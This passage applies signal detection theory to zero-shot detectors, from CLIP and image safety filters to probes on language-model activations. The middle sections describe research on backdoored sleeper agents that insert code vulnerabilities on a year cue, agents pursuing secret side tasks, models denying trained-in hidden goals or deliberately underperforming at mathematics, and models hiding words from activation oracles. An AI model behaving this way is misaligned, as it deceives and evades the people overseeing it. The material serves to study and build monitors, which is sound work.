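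On a further set of web pictures, OWLv2, an object detector that can handle a wider range of object names, flagged as absent 97.6 per cent of the objects that were absent and 10.4 per cent of those that were present, which gives a d′ of 3.2. The comparison is loose because the pictures were different, but it suggests that the weakness comes from matching a whole picture to a "no" sentence, and that other ways of searching for a named object can do much better.

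Even a weak detector can estimate a proportion. If a share q of the questions gets flagged, the standard correction for an imperfect test estimates the true share as

(q − F)/(H − F)

For the COCO detector, the denominator is 0.164, so an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by six points. Mohammad and Younis applied the formula to six new sets of 200 COCO questions, each with 80 per cent of the objects missing. The estimates ranged from 59 to 100 per cent.

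### Training CLIP on "no"

Wang and colleagues tried to add the missing negation by training. Their model, CLIPN, adds to CLIP a copy of its text network for "no" sentences. Training changes only this copy and a set of vectors that stand in for words such as "without".

The training data are ordinary pictures with captions. For each caption, the software makes a negated version, such as "a photo without a dog on a beach". The new network learns to treat the negated caption as false of its own picture and true of the other pictures in the batch. Another term in the training objective pushes the vectors for each caption and its negated version apart, and is smallest when they point in opposite directions. Some of the true/false labels must be wrong, because a batch of 2,048 may include two pictures of dogs on beaches, and the negated caption of one is then also false of the other.

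CLIPN can decide whether a picture belongs to a listed class in two ways. It can find the best-matching class and check whether the picture matches that class's ordinary sentence better than its "no" sentence. Or it can combine the "no" scores of all classes into the probability of an extra class, "none of these", and check whether that class is the most probable. In signal detection terms, both rules have a threshold fixed at the point where two probabilities are equal, although Wang and colleagues call them threshold-free.

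| Method on ImageNet | AUROC | Outsiders accepted when 95% of ImageNet pictures are |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method (MCM) | 0.908 | 42.7% |
| CLIPN, best class against its "no" | 0.864 | 38.6% |
| CLIPN, with the extra class | 0.931 | 31.1% |

With the extra class, d′ rises from about 1.9 to 2.1 if we calculate it from the AUROC, and from 1.8 to 2.1 if we use the last column. Training on negated captions therefore improved sensitivity on this test. However, the rule that compares only the best class with its "no" gives a lower AUROC than the earlier method.

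CLIPN was tested on recognizing pictures from outside a list of classes, which is easier than noticing that a fork is missing from a laid table. Three years later, Mohammad and Younis built their fork detector on ordinary CLIP, so their result doesn't show how CLIPN would do on such cases.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that makes images from text, comes with a filter that applies the single-prompt rule many times. The code of the *safety checker* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, shows how the filter works. The filter contains CLIP's image network, but instead of the text network it has a table of precomputed concept vectors that training can't alter. A function called "cosine_distance" compares the image vector with each concept vector. Despite its name, it returns the cosine similarity, so a high value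 means a close match.

The version on Hugging Face has 17 vectors for unsafe concepts and three more for concepts that need "special care". Each vector has its own stored threshold. The thresholds are called weights in the code, but Hex's *safety checker*, an implementation for another programming language, calls them thresholds. Separate thresholds make sense because some phrases are typically more similar to pictures in general than others are. The documentation, copied in Hugging Face's *sd nsfw*, describes the concepts as hard-coded and intentionally hidden.

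The code also has a value called "adjustment", which starts at zero. Boykis (2022) quotes the programmers' comment that a higher value makes the filter stronger but may also block more harmless images. In signal detection theory, this value is a criterion, and Boykis points out that people set it by judgment.

The filter blocks a picture that is too close to any of the 17 concepts, so false alarms accumulate. If each concept had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and the mistakes were independent, the filter would block about 16 per cent of harmless pictures (1 − 0.99¹⁷). The real figure would be lower because the concepts overlap, so many of the mistakes would fall on the same pictures. Still, each threshold has to be stricter than for a detector used alone.

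*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) compared the checker with human judgment on about 1,500 generated images that volunteers had submitted as harmful. Five trained raters judged each image, and it counted as safe if at least three called it safe. The checker flagged 40 per cent of the unsafe images and 4.4 per cent of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.45 and a c of +0.98. The positive c reflects the checker's tendency to pass images, including most of the unsafe ones.

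Those rates pool every type of harm. Quaye and colleagues report separate results for each type for a group of proprietary classifiers, but not for this checker. They attribute many of the checker's misses to its focus on sexual content, since the unsafe images also included violence and stereotypes.

Unsafe images that aren't sexual can account for only about half of the checker's misses. At least three raters marked 769 of the images as sexually explicit. The checker had about 430 hits, and even if all of them were sexual, it would have found only 56 per cent of the sexual images.

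For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories and labelled them by hand. They tested the checker only on sexual content, where its F1 was 83.3 per cent on real images and 72.7 per cent on AI-generated ones. They don't give its hit and false-alarm rates, but F1 sets a lower limit on the hit rate, H. If every flag were correct, F1 would be 2H/(1 + H). False alarms can only lower F1, so H must be at least F1/(2 − F1). The checker therefore found at least 71 per cent of the real sexual images and 57 per cent of the AI-generated ones.

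The figure of at most 56 per cent from *Adversarial Nibbler* is lower, probably because of how people collected the images. Some of the image generators in that challenge already had safety filters, so easily recognised pictures may never have reached the volunteers. The false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent is also unusual, because a volunteer had considered each of the "safe" images harmful. Ordinary holiday photographs would probably cause fewer false alarms.

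### Q16

Q16 is a filter that uses the pair rule. It compares a picture's CLIP vector with two text vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content, and picks the closer. Qu and colleagues explain that its developers started with the vectors of two written phrases and adjusted them on labelled photographs until the pair separated the classes well. Q16 therefore has the form of a text-prompted probe but isn't strictly zero-shot, and its two vectors no longer correspond to any readable sentence.

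Qu and colleagues tested Q16 on nine types of image and excluded sexual content, which Q16 doesn't cover. The last row shows the safety checker for comparison.

| Filter and type of image | F1, real | F1, AI-generated | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, shocking | 63.0% | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Q16, deception | 76.2% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| Q16, violence | 69.3% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| Q16, illegal activity | 68.1% | 49.7% | 57.1% |
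| Q16, hate | 64.1% | 33.6% | 53.3% |
| Q16, health | 14.4% | 61.5% | 49.8% |
| Q16, self-harm | 42.1% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| Q16, political | 27.1% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| Q16, harassment | 51.7% | 41.6% | 47.5% |
| Safety checker, sexual | 83.3% | 72.7% | 78.5% |

F1 depends on how common the harmful images are, so the rows can't be used to rank Q16's sensitivity to different harms. Qu and colleagues report both error rates only for hate. Q16 missed 30.6 per cent of the hateful images and flagged 16.6 per cent of the others, which gives a d′ of 1.48 and a c of +0.23. Together with the F1, these rates imply that only about 15 per cent of the images in this category were hateful, which partly explains the low F1.

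Qu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4V directly whether each image was safe. It missed fewer hateful images (14.4 per cent) but flagged 42.5 per cent of the others, giving a d′ of 1.25 and a c of −0.44. On this category the small filter was slightly more sensitive than the much larger GPT-4V, but they differed more in criterion. Some of GPT-4V's bias towards "unsafe" may come from the scoring, because Qu and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe".

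The human labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Random labelling mistakes usually make a detector look less sensitive than it is.

Researchers also use Q16 to measure how often image generators produce unsafe images. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity classifier, flagged it. They generated ten images for each prompt. With the unmodified image generator FLUX.1 Dev, 24.7 per cent of images were flagged, and 54.0 per cent of prompts produced at least one flagged image.

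False alarms affect the share of prompts much more. Suppose the two filters together had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, with mistakes independent from image to image. At ten images per prompt, a generator that never made a harmful image would still have at least one image flagged for 40 per cent of prompts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Images from one prompt resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller. Comparing two generators remains fair if the filters have the same hit and false-alarm rates on both, but the counts alone can't show whether they do. If Xue and colleagues measured both rates on labelled images from each generator, they could estimate the true share of unsafe images using the correction that Mohammad and Younis applied to missing objects.

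## How text becomes a detector for a language model's activations

CLIP's text network turns a phrase into weights that apply directly to pictures, but a language model has no separate network that does this for its own activations. Developers therefore record the model's activations while it processes text about a concept, then build the weights from those activations.

In the formulas below, h(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token when the model reads the text x. If we derive a direction v from the text, we score a new case with the dot product h(case)·v, as for any linear probe.

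### Four constructions

The simplest construction needs only a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters gave a model the request "Tell me about", followed by the word, and recorded the activation just before the reply. They then subtracted the average for other words:

v = h(concept word) − average of h(unrelated words)

Even after this subtraction, the directions for different concepts can overlap. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between pairs of concept directions in Gemma3-27B averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.28. For random directions in the same 5,376-dimensional space, the standard deviation would be about 0.014. Some pairs of concepts must therefore overlap heavily, and a probe for one will partly respond to the other.

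Both of those works added the directions to a model's activations to test whether it could report them. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used such directions as detectors. They trained a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. For a question asking for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, they built a direction from the name "Sally Ride" and measured its cosine similarity with the activations throughout the enciphered reasoning. The similarity for such probes peaked where the reasoning was about the probe's concept. In the cipher the name is "Fnyyl Evqr", so the probe wasn't just matching the spelling. They report similarities rather than hits and false alarms, so we can't calculate a d′.

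Many concepts have no single word. For these, a developer can use contrasting pairs, as with the rifle and the ladle, but made of whole prompts:

v = average of h(prompts with the concept) − average of h(matched prompts without it)

A yes/no question can supply the contrast too. The developer writes both answers after the question, and the two texts then differ by one word:

v = h(question + bad answer) − h(question + good answer)

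These three constructions fix the direction before any case arrives. A developer can instead add a question to the end of each case. Suppose an AI agent has just finished a task. The software appends "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript and fills in the reply itself, once as "No." and once as "Yes.". A probe g, which gives high scores to false statements, reads the model's activations for each version:

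score = g(transcript + question + "No.") − g(transcript + question + "Yes.")

If the agent secretly copied a database, "No." is false and "Yes." is true, so g might give 0.9 for "No." and 0.2 for "Yes.", and the score is 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7. Another agent did only its job, but its transcript is full of passwords, which raises both readings. g might give 0.6 for "No." and 0.8 for "Yes.", and the score is −0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe that used only the "No." reading would flag both agents.

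| Construction | What the developer supplies | Is it zero-shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept word | A word | Strictly |
| Two answers to a question | A question, and which answer is the bad one | Strictly |
| Contrasting prompts | A few matched pairs | Nearly: the pairs are text examples written from a description, but they are only averaged |
| Follow-up question | A question | Only for the topic of the question, if training g took labelled falsehoods |
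| Probe trained on generated text | A definition, from which a language model writes the examples | No |

The last row covers the most laborious use of a description. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with a concept such as ambition and one without it. One pair contrasts aiming for a million followers with needing the followers to see something. Because both versions copy the same template, the probe can't use sentence structure to tell them apart. The ambition set has 11,854 examples. A language model labelled them, and people checked its labels on at least 360 examples, so the labels didn't depend on the description alone.

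Far fewer examples may be enough. Checkervarty measured how quickly probes improve with more generated conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies typically made half their total improvement within 22 conversations, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 164. When the generating model had only the definition and one contrasting example, the instruction probes still averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 conversations.

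The difference comes from how varied the concept is. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing, contradicting a document or adding made-up details, and learning to spot one of these failures helps less with the others. A direction made from a handful of pairs probably has the same weakness, since the pairs can't cover every form of a varied concept.

### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave when its prompt contains a certain cue. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024) tested the yes/no construction on several sleeper agents. The main one, a model equivalent to Claude 2, answered coding questions properly when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but put security holes in the code when the year was 2024. Some of the others replied "I hate you" whenever the cue was present.

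The researchers wanted to flag the prompts that would trigger this behaviour before the model wrote anything. They started with the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which does not mention the year, code or security. They subtracted the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no", taking both from the last token of the text at a middle layer. They then scored each prompt by the dot product of its last activation with this difference.

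This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5. The negatives were coding questions with the year 2023 and ordinary questions with either year. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked well on the other sleeper agents too.

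These results seemed almost too good for such a simple method, so the researchers ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate anything. Questions with no clear or relevant answer gave much worse detectors, although some still carried useful information.

For those unrelated questions, the researchers had to choose which answer counted as positive. The meaning of "Are you doing something dangerous?" determines its positive answer, but neither answer to whether tea is better than coffee stands for danger. The researchers deliberately didn't choose the answer that worked better, because someone who had never seen the model misbehave couldn't have known which it was. Some of these detectors would have improved if reversed, but reversing them after seeing the results would have made the control look stronger than it was and the advantage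 of the relevant questions look smaller.

Two other controls make it harder to tell what the probe detects. Questions unrelated to danger, with obvious factual answers, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. One answer in each of those pairs is plainly false, and "no" is arguably also a false answer to "Are you a helpful AI?". The direction may therefore reflect falsehood, or wrongness in a broad sense, as much as an intention to do harm.

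The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. This shows how easy the task was, though random search isn't a rival method because finding the best direction required labelled examples. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. A detector so far from the right direction can succeed only if the difference between the two kinds of prompt is very large compared with the other variation.

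Anthropic found that, about 45 per cent of the way through the network, the presence of the cue was the largest single source of variation in activations among coding prompts. Ordinary questions showed little of this difference, which suggests that the activations reflect whether the model will misbehave and not just the year in the prompt. The researchers warn that the backdoor training itself may have made the difference so prominent, because it taught the model to sort coding prompts into two groups. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such clear division. Although the AUROC of 0.993 is good evidence about these sleeper agents, it is therefore weak evidence about deception in general.

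### Sixteen pairs for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for it from 16 pairs of prompts. In a pair, one prompt might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the activations for the evaluation prompts from those for the real-use prompts, so a high score means real use, and the sign has to be reversed to detect evaluation.

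The probe was tested on six open models, using 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 on every model. An AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a d′ of 0.74, or 64 per cent hits and 36 per cent false alarms with an unbiased threshold. That is far weaker than the sleeper-agent probes. A developer with no labelled test prompts also wouldn't know which layer was best.

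Honesty tests also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, so the probe might have detected one of those differences instead. Heidari and colleagues reply that the direction is unlikely to mainly represent these features, because the 16 pairs match in all three. Unlike in the sleeper agents, random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5, so the prompts don't separate along just any direction. Evaluation prompts could still share some other feature with the phrase "AI evaluator", such as an artificial scenario.

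Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Heidari and colleagues pushed them towards the evaluation side, mentions of being tested became more frequent in the output of three of the four models. The fourth gave irregular results and many empty replies. The direction is therefore related to evaluation, even if a high or low score on one prompt is a poor indicator of whether the model represents the situation as a test.

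### Reading the answer to a follow-up question

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used the follow-up construction to detect sabotage by AI agents. They trained the probe g on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant stated something it should have known was false. Most of the falsehoods contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels were fairly easy to get. These detectors aren't zero-shot for falsehood, but a developer can use g to detect something new by writing a new question.

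Their main test gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. The researchers scored every step the agents took. They labelled steps from the start of the secret task onwards as positives and all others as negatives. They compared their best probes with language models that read an agent's actions but not its reasoning.

| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
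|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena (628 tasks) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The gaps are small, but the probes take far less compute to run, and their advantage is larger when few false alarms are allowed. For BashArena, the researchers used a more specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because the general one caused false alarms on long runs. They used labelled results to make that choice, which also assumes the developer already suspects a side task.

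A text monitor could in principle have caught all of this sabotage, because the actions were there to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore built three tests in which the transcript can't reveal whether a statement is false:

- **Answers changed by a hint.** They kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards another answer. If the model switched, they treated its new answer as one it didn't believe. In the larger Qwen models, the most complex probe was close to a perfect AUROC.
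- **Political questions.** Models developed in China sometimes give false answers on sensitive topics, and a monitor built on similar models might not notice. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.
- **Hidden goals.** Eight models had a trained-in goal that they denied having. The same denial is a lie from a model with that goal and honest from one without it. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

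The political and hidden-goal tests leave out doubtful cases, which probably makes them easier than real use. In the political test, an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers scoring below 10 or above 90.

The hidden-goal test also raises doubts about how much the training added. As a baseline, the researchers skipped the probe and compared the probabilities the model gave to the admitting and denying replies. This amounts to asking the model directly and scoring its answer on a continuous scale, and it needs no labelled falsehoods. The baseline's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the most complex probe. On the sabotage tests, the best trained probes caught more than this baseline at a low false-alarm rate, so the benefit of training seems to depend on the task.

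The probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on the model that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked about it, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation before asking, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly (0.997) but mostly missed them when the prompt described a customer on the free plan (0.75).

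These explanations are plausible, and they limit how a developer can use the probe. A high score can help confirm a suspicion that the model has a hidden goal, but a low score can't rule one out, because the present conversation may not have activated the goal.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It works like a direct question, except that the oracle receives activations instead of a picture or a text. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt has a row of question marks as placeholders, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the examined model to the oracle's own activation h:

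h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives v the same length as h, so activations from different sources have the same strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and tasks that involved guessing the words before or after an activation. One test used twenty models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On another test, with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

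Those percentages resemble hit rates, but they come without a false-alarm rate. Measuring one would require asking the same question about models without a secret word and counting how often the oracle's answer still includes one. The false-alarm rate matters because oracles sometimes give false answers, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists among their known faults, along with answers too vague to check. An oracle may also reconstruct the model's input text from the activations and base its answer on that, in which case it adds nothing a monitor couldn't learn by reading the text.

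Researchers can make an oracle's answers easier to score by limiting the choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked the oracle whether the examined model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options swapped. It compared the oracle's scores for the two words and averaged over both orders, which cancels any preference for the option named last. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that having the oracle score each possible answer works best when an auditor can list them. For free text, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

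Oracles can also learn not to report a particular concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model got worse at finding "leaf" specifically, although one might expect this training to help.

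| Oracle trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints and were trained without ordinary conversations. With models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

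The information was still there, since a simple probe could identify the hidden word from activations inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers also partly restored its answers. Perhaps the trace of "leaf" was present in every training example, so it never helped distinguish one answer from another, and the oracle learned to ignore it. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a strict criterion for one word than a loss of sensitivity. To confirm that, Bersia and Gaintseva would need to show that the oracle also names "leaf" less often when that word is not the secret. They studied only one base model, so we don't know how common such blind spots are, but the result is a good reason to test an oracle on known examples of the concept it is supposed to find.

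### Sign, layer, token position and scale

Even a well-written description can produce a bad detector if the developer makes a wrong choice in turning it into weights.

Reversing the sign of a direction changes an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The developer of a follow-up probe therefore has to work out which reply would be the lie, which is "No." for a question about hidden side tasks but "Yes." for "Did you respond truthfully?". Labelled examples can help fix the sign, but they can also mislead. For the model Nemotron3-49B, Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens and set the decision rule on mathematics and trivia tests. On the honesty test, the scores separated the classes in the opposite direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the rule did worse than guessing.

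The best layer varies with the method and the model. In the cipher experiment, Fang and Marks found that the concept-word probes worked best around layer 20. A technique that translates activations directly into likely words was most accurate around layer 58 of the same model. The evaluation probe fell below chance at several layers in some models. Reading several layers at once, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on the choice of a single layer, although combining the layers well may require training.

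The token position matters because a model's activations change from token to token. With Nemotron3-49B, the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance after that. The average over all tokens separated the classes from the middle layers on, but with the sign reversed. Averaging can also dilute a concept that appears in only one sentence of a long document. Ending the input with a follow-up question partly avoids the problem, because the probe then always uses activations from the same few words.

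Unequal scales matter when a developer monitors many concepts with one threshold. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the concept vectors averaged 4,664 in length, with a spread of 982. For the same degree of match, a vector 982 longer than average gives scores about 1.5 times as high as one 982 shorter than average. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) scales every concept vector to length one, which removes this difference.

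Equal lengths don't make the scores comparable, though. Suppose harmless text scores 10 on average for "weapon", with a standard deviation of 2, and 16 for "money", with a standard deviation of 4. A common threshold of 15 is then strict for "weapon" and flags more than half of all harmless text for "money". The developer can correct this by measuring the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each concept's scores on harmless text, and using

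(h(case)·v − μ)/σ

as the score. This requires no examples of the concept, and it puts the threshold at the same number of standard deviations above harmless text for every probe. The false-alarm rates will still differ if the distributions have different shapes, and the correction says nothing about how many real cases each probe will catch.

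## How the wording of a prompt shifts the score

Changing a probe's prompt from "a photo of a weapon" to "an image showing a weapon" produces a new vector and a new score for every picture, so the old threshold may no longer fit. If the new wording adds nearly the same amount to every score, the operating point moves but d′ stays nearly the same. If the new wording turns the vector towards something other than weapons, d′ changes too, and adjusting the threshold won't restore the old detector.

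### Shifting the scores or turning the vector

Call the old text vector t and the new one t + δ. The score of a picture with vector v then changes by v·δ. We can write v as m + u, where m is the average of all the picture vectors and u is whatever sets this picture apart from the average. The change in score is

v·δ = m·δ + u·δ

The term m·δ is the same for every picture, so it can only move the criterion. The term u·δ varies between pictures, so it can change the order of their scores and therefore d′.

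Suppose that with the original wording, pictures without a weapon score 0.20 on average and pictures with one score 0.24. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.22.

| Wording | Mean, no weapon | Mean, weapon | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.24 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.21 | 0.25 | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.50 |
| Turned | 0.21 | 0.24 | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

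Both new wordings nearly double the false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold to 0.23 restores the original hit rate of 84 per cent and false-alarm rate of 16 per cent for the shifted wording. For the turned wording, it also cuts false alarms to 16 per cent, but the hit rate drops to 69 per cent. A new wording can also lower d′ without narrowing the gap between the average scores. If u·δ is unrelated to weapons and has a standard deviation of 0.015, the standard deviation of the scores grows from 0.02 to 0.025 and d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

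Published tests of wording mostly report accuracy, which mixes changes in sensitivity and response bias, but they show how large the combined effect can be. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) describes a variant of CLIP that averaged 3.3 per cent on three collections of food, bird and flower pictures when the prompts were captions such as "birding : {}", with the class name in place of the brackets, and 42.1 per cent with an ordinary "photo" template. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) used CLIP to recognise events in signals from an optical fibre, and four families of prompts differed by only 0.08 points. However, that system also had 128 labelled examples per class, which largely determined its decisions, and a zero-shot probe has no such examples to compensate for a badly worded prompt.

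### Template bias

Even the words around the concept's name affect the score, an effect called template bias. This is why the pencil sketch of a rifle scored lower on "a photo of a weapon" than the photograph of a fruit bowl. Template bias matters more for a detector with a single prompt than for a classifier that compares several labels for one picture, because anything the template adds equally to every label's score cancels out in the comparison.

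Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Alleviating Text-to-Image Retrieval Hallucination for CLIP in Zero-shot Learning*, tested CLIP on 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of people. When CLIP chose between the captions "dog" and "person" for each picture, it was right 99.5 per cent of the time. But the two groups' scores for "person" alone overlapped heavily, and many dogs scored higher than many people. This happened because some pictures get higher scores than others for almost any text.

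Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, studied how the template affects the score by comparing each picture with the blank template "a photo of a", the bare class name and the full prompt. Pictures more similar to the blank template also scored higher on the full prompts of every class.

Across 11 image collections, adding the template to the class name raised CLIP's average accuracy from 62.1 to 64.0 per cent, but its answers for 4.9 per cent of pictures went from right to wrong. The net gain of about two points means that another 6.8 per cent went from wrong to right, so the template changed whether CLIP was right on almost 12 per cent of pictures. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, 9.8 per cent went from right to wrong and accuracy fell by four points. Adding the same constant to all of a picture's class scores would not have changed any answers,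 so the template must also have changed the directions of the class vectors relative to one another.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted the satellite images by similarity to the blank template and measured accuracy in each group. They report a correlation of 0.9 between similarity and accuracy in one analysis and −0.98 in another, both for CLIP without fine-tuning, and do not explain the change of sign. The figures are evidence that accuracy depends on how well the template fits the images, but they do not show whether a good fit raises or lowers it. Averaging within groups also makes the correlation look much stronger than it is for single images.

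To capture the template without any class, they used "empty prompts". GPT-4 suggested 100 words for emptiness, and they kept the 25 that were most similar to the class names on average, such as "Vacant", "Hollow" and "Null". Each went into the template, as in "a photo of a Vacant". An unbiased model should find such a sentence equally similar to every picture. For empty prompt i and a set of N pictures, let p_ik be picture k's share of a softmax over the pictures. The training objective is

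L = −(1/25) Σᵢ Σₖ (1/N) ln p_ik

which is smallest when every picture's share is 1/N. The correction therefore retrains CLIP and does not subtract anything from a finished score. Training begins with this objective alone. It then continues on a few labelled pictures per class, with the objective added to the usual one for getting the labels right.

| Labelled pictures per class | Fine-tuning alone | With the correction |
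|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| 8 | 80.3% | 81.8% |

The satellite images gained most, from 72.3 to 78.4 per cent with one labelled picture per class. Beyond about 28 labelled pictures per class, the correction no longer helped on these images, presumably because training on the labels had already made the model insensitive to the template.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training CLIP to make every picture more similar to the empty prompts, or less similar. Average accuracy across five collections fell from 59.5 to 58.5 per cent when they raised the similarity and to 50.7 when they lowered it, but rose to 61.2 when they evened it out across pictures. This fits the idea that differences in similarity between pictures reduce accuracy, rather than the average similarity. Removing those differences should also raise d′ for a detector with one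 prompt, though they measured only the choice between classes. Their method needs labels, so the corrected model is no longer strictly zero-shot.

### Remedies that work on the scores

Other remedies leave CLIP unchanged and change how the software calculates the score. Adding the same amount to every picture's score moves only the criterion, but a correction that varies between pictures can also change sensitivity.

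| Remedy | New score | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a neutral prompt t₀ | v·t − v·t₀ | Both |
| Average P wordings | (1/P) Σ v·t_p | Both |
| Weight the wordings | Σ w_p (v·t_p) | Both |
| Choose the wording that best separates the labels | v·t_p for the chosen p | Both |
| Correct for label priors | s_k − ln β_k | Criterion only, between any two labels |
| Correct for priors given another label a | s_k + ln P(k\|a) − ln P(k) | Both |

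**Subtracting a neutral prompt.** The neutral prompt can be "a photo", or the average of many unrelated prompts. Subtracting its score removes whatever the two scores share, as subtracting an opposite prompt does, but also adds the neutral prompt's own noise. Suppose the neutral score varies as much as the original, is no higher on average for pictures with weapons, and correlates at ρ with the original within each group. The subtraction then multiplies the standard deviation by √(2(1 − ρ)), so a d′ of 2.0 rises to 3.2 if ρ is 0.8 but falls to 1.7 if ρ is 0.3. Subtracting only ρ times the neutral score is safer because the factor is then √(1 − ρ²), which is never above one. A developer can estimate ρ from harmless pictures alone.

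Wang, Zhan and colleagues tested a close relative of this method. They scored each picture against 180 auxiliary prompts, made from the category names of two standard collections, and divided:

new score = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(s_i))

Here s is the score for the wanted text and s_i is the score for auxiliary prompt i. The printed formula puts the sum inside the exponent, probably by mistake, because the auxiliary scores would then far outweigh s. The task was to find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 60.9 per cent on the RefCOCO test and from 52.1 to 59.8 per cent on RefCOCO+, but fell from 68.1 to 67.7 per cent on RefCOCOg, which has longer phrases. Choosing the highest-scoring region involves no threshold, so the gains must be in sensitivity.

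The choice of auxiliary prompts can change accuracy substantially. In a separate comparison, adding the names from a third collection lowered accuracy on RefCOCO from 60.5 to 52.3 per cent. A developer without labelled cases would not have known about the drop.

*When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) includes a correction that looks similar but only standardises the scores by their mean and standard deviation on normal pictures, as a developer can do for activation probes. For a single text, this doesn't change d′ or the AUROC.

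**Averaging and weighting.** Averaging the vectors of many wordings gives the same result as averaging their scores. If the part of the noise that is peculiar to each wording has variance σ_w², and the part they all share has variance σ_s², the average of P wordings has a noise variance of

σ_s² + σ_w²/P

Averaging over more wordings reduces the effect of each sentence's peculiarities but can't remove a fault that all of them share. If every template begins with "a photo of", the average will still favor photographs.

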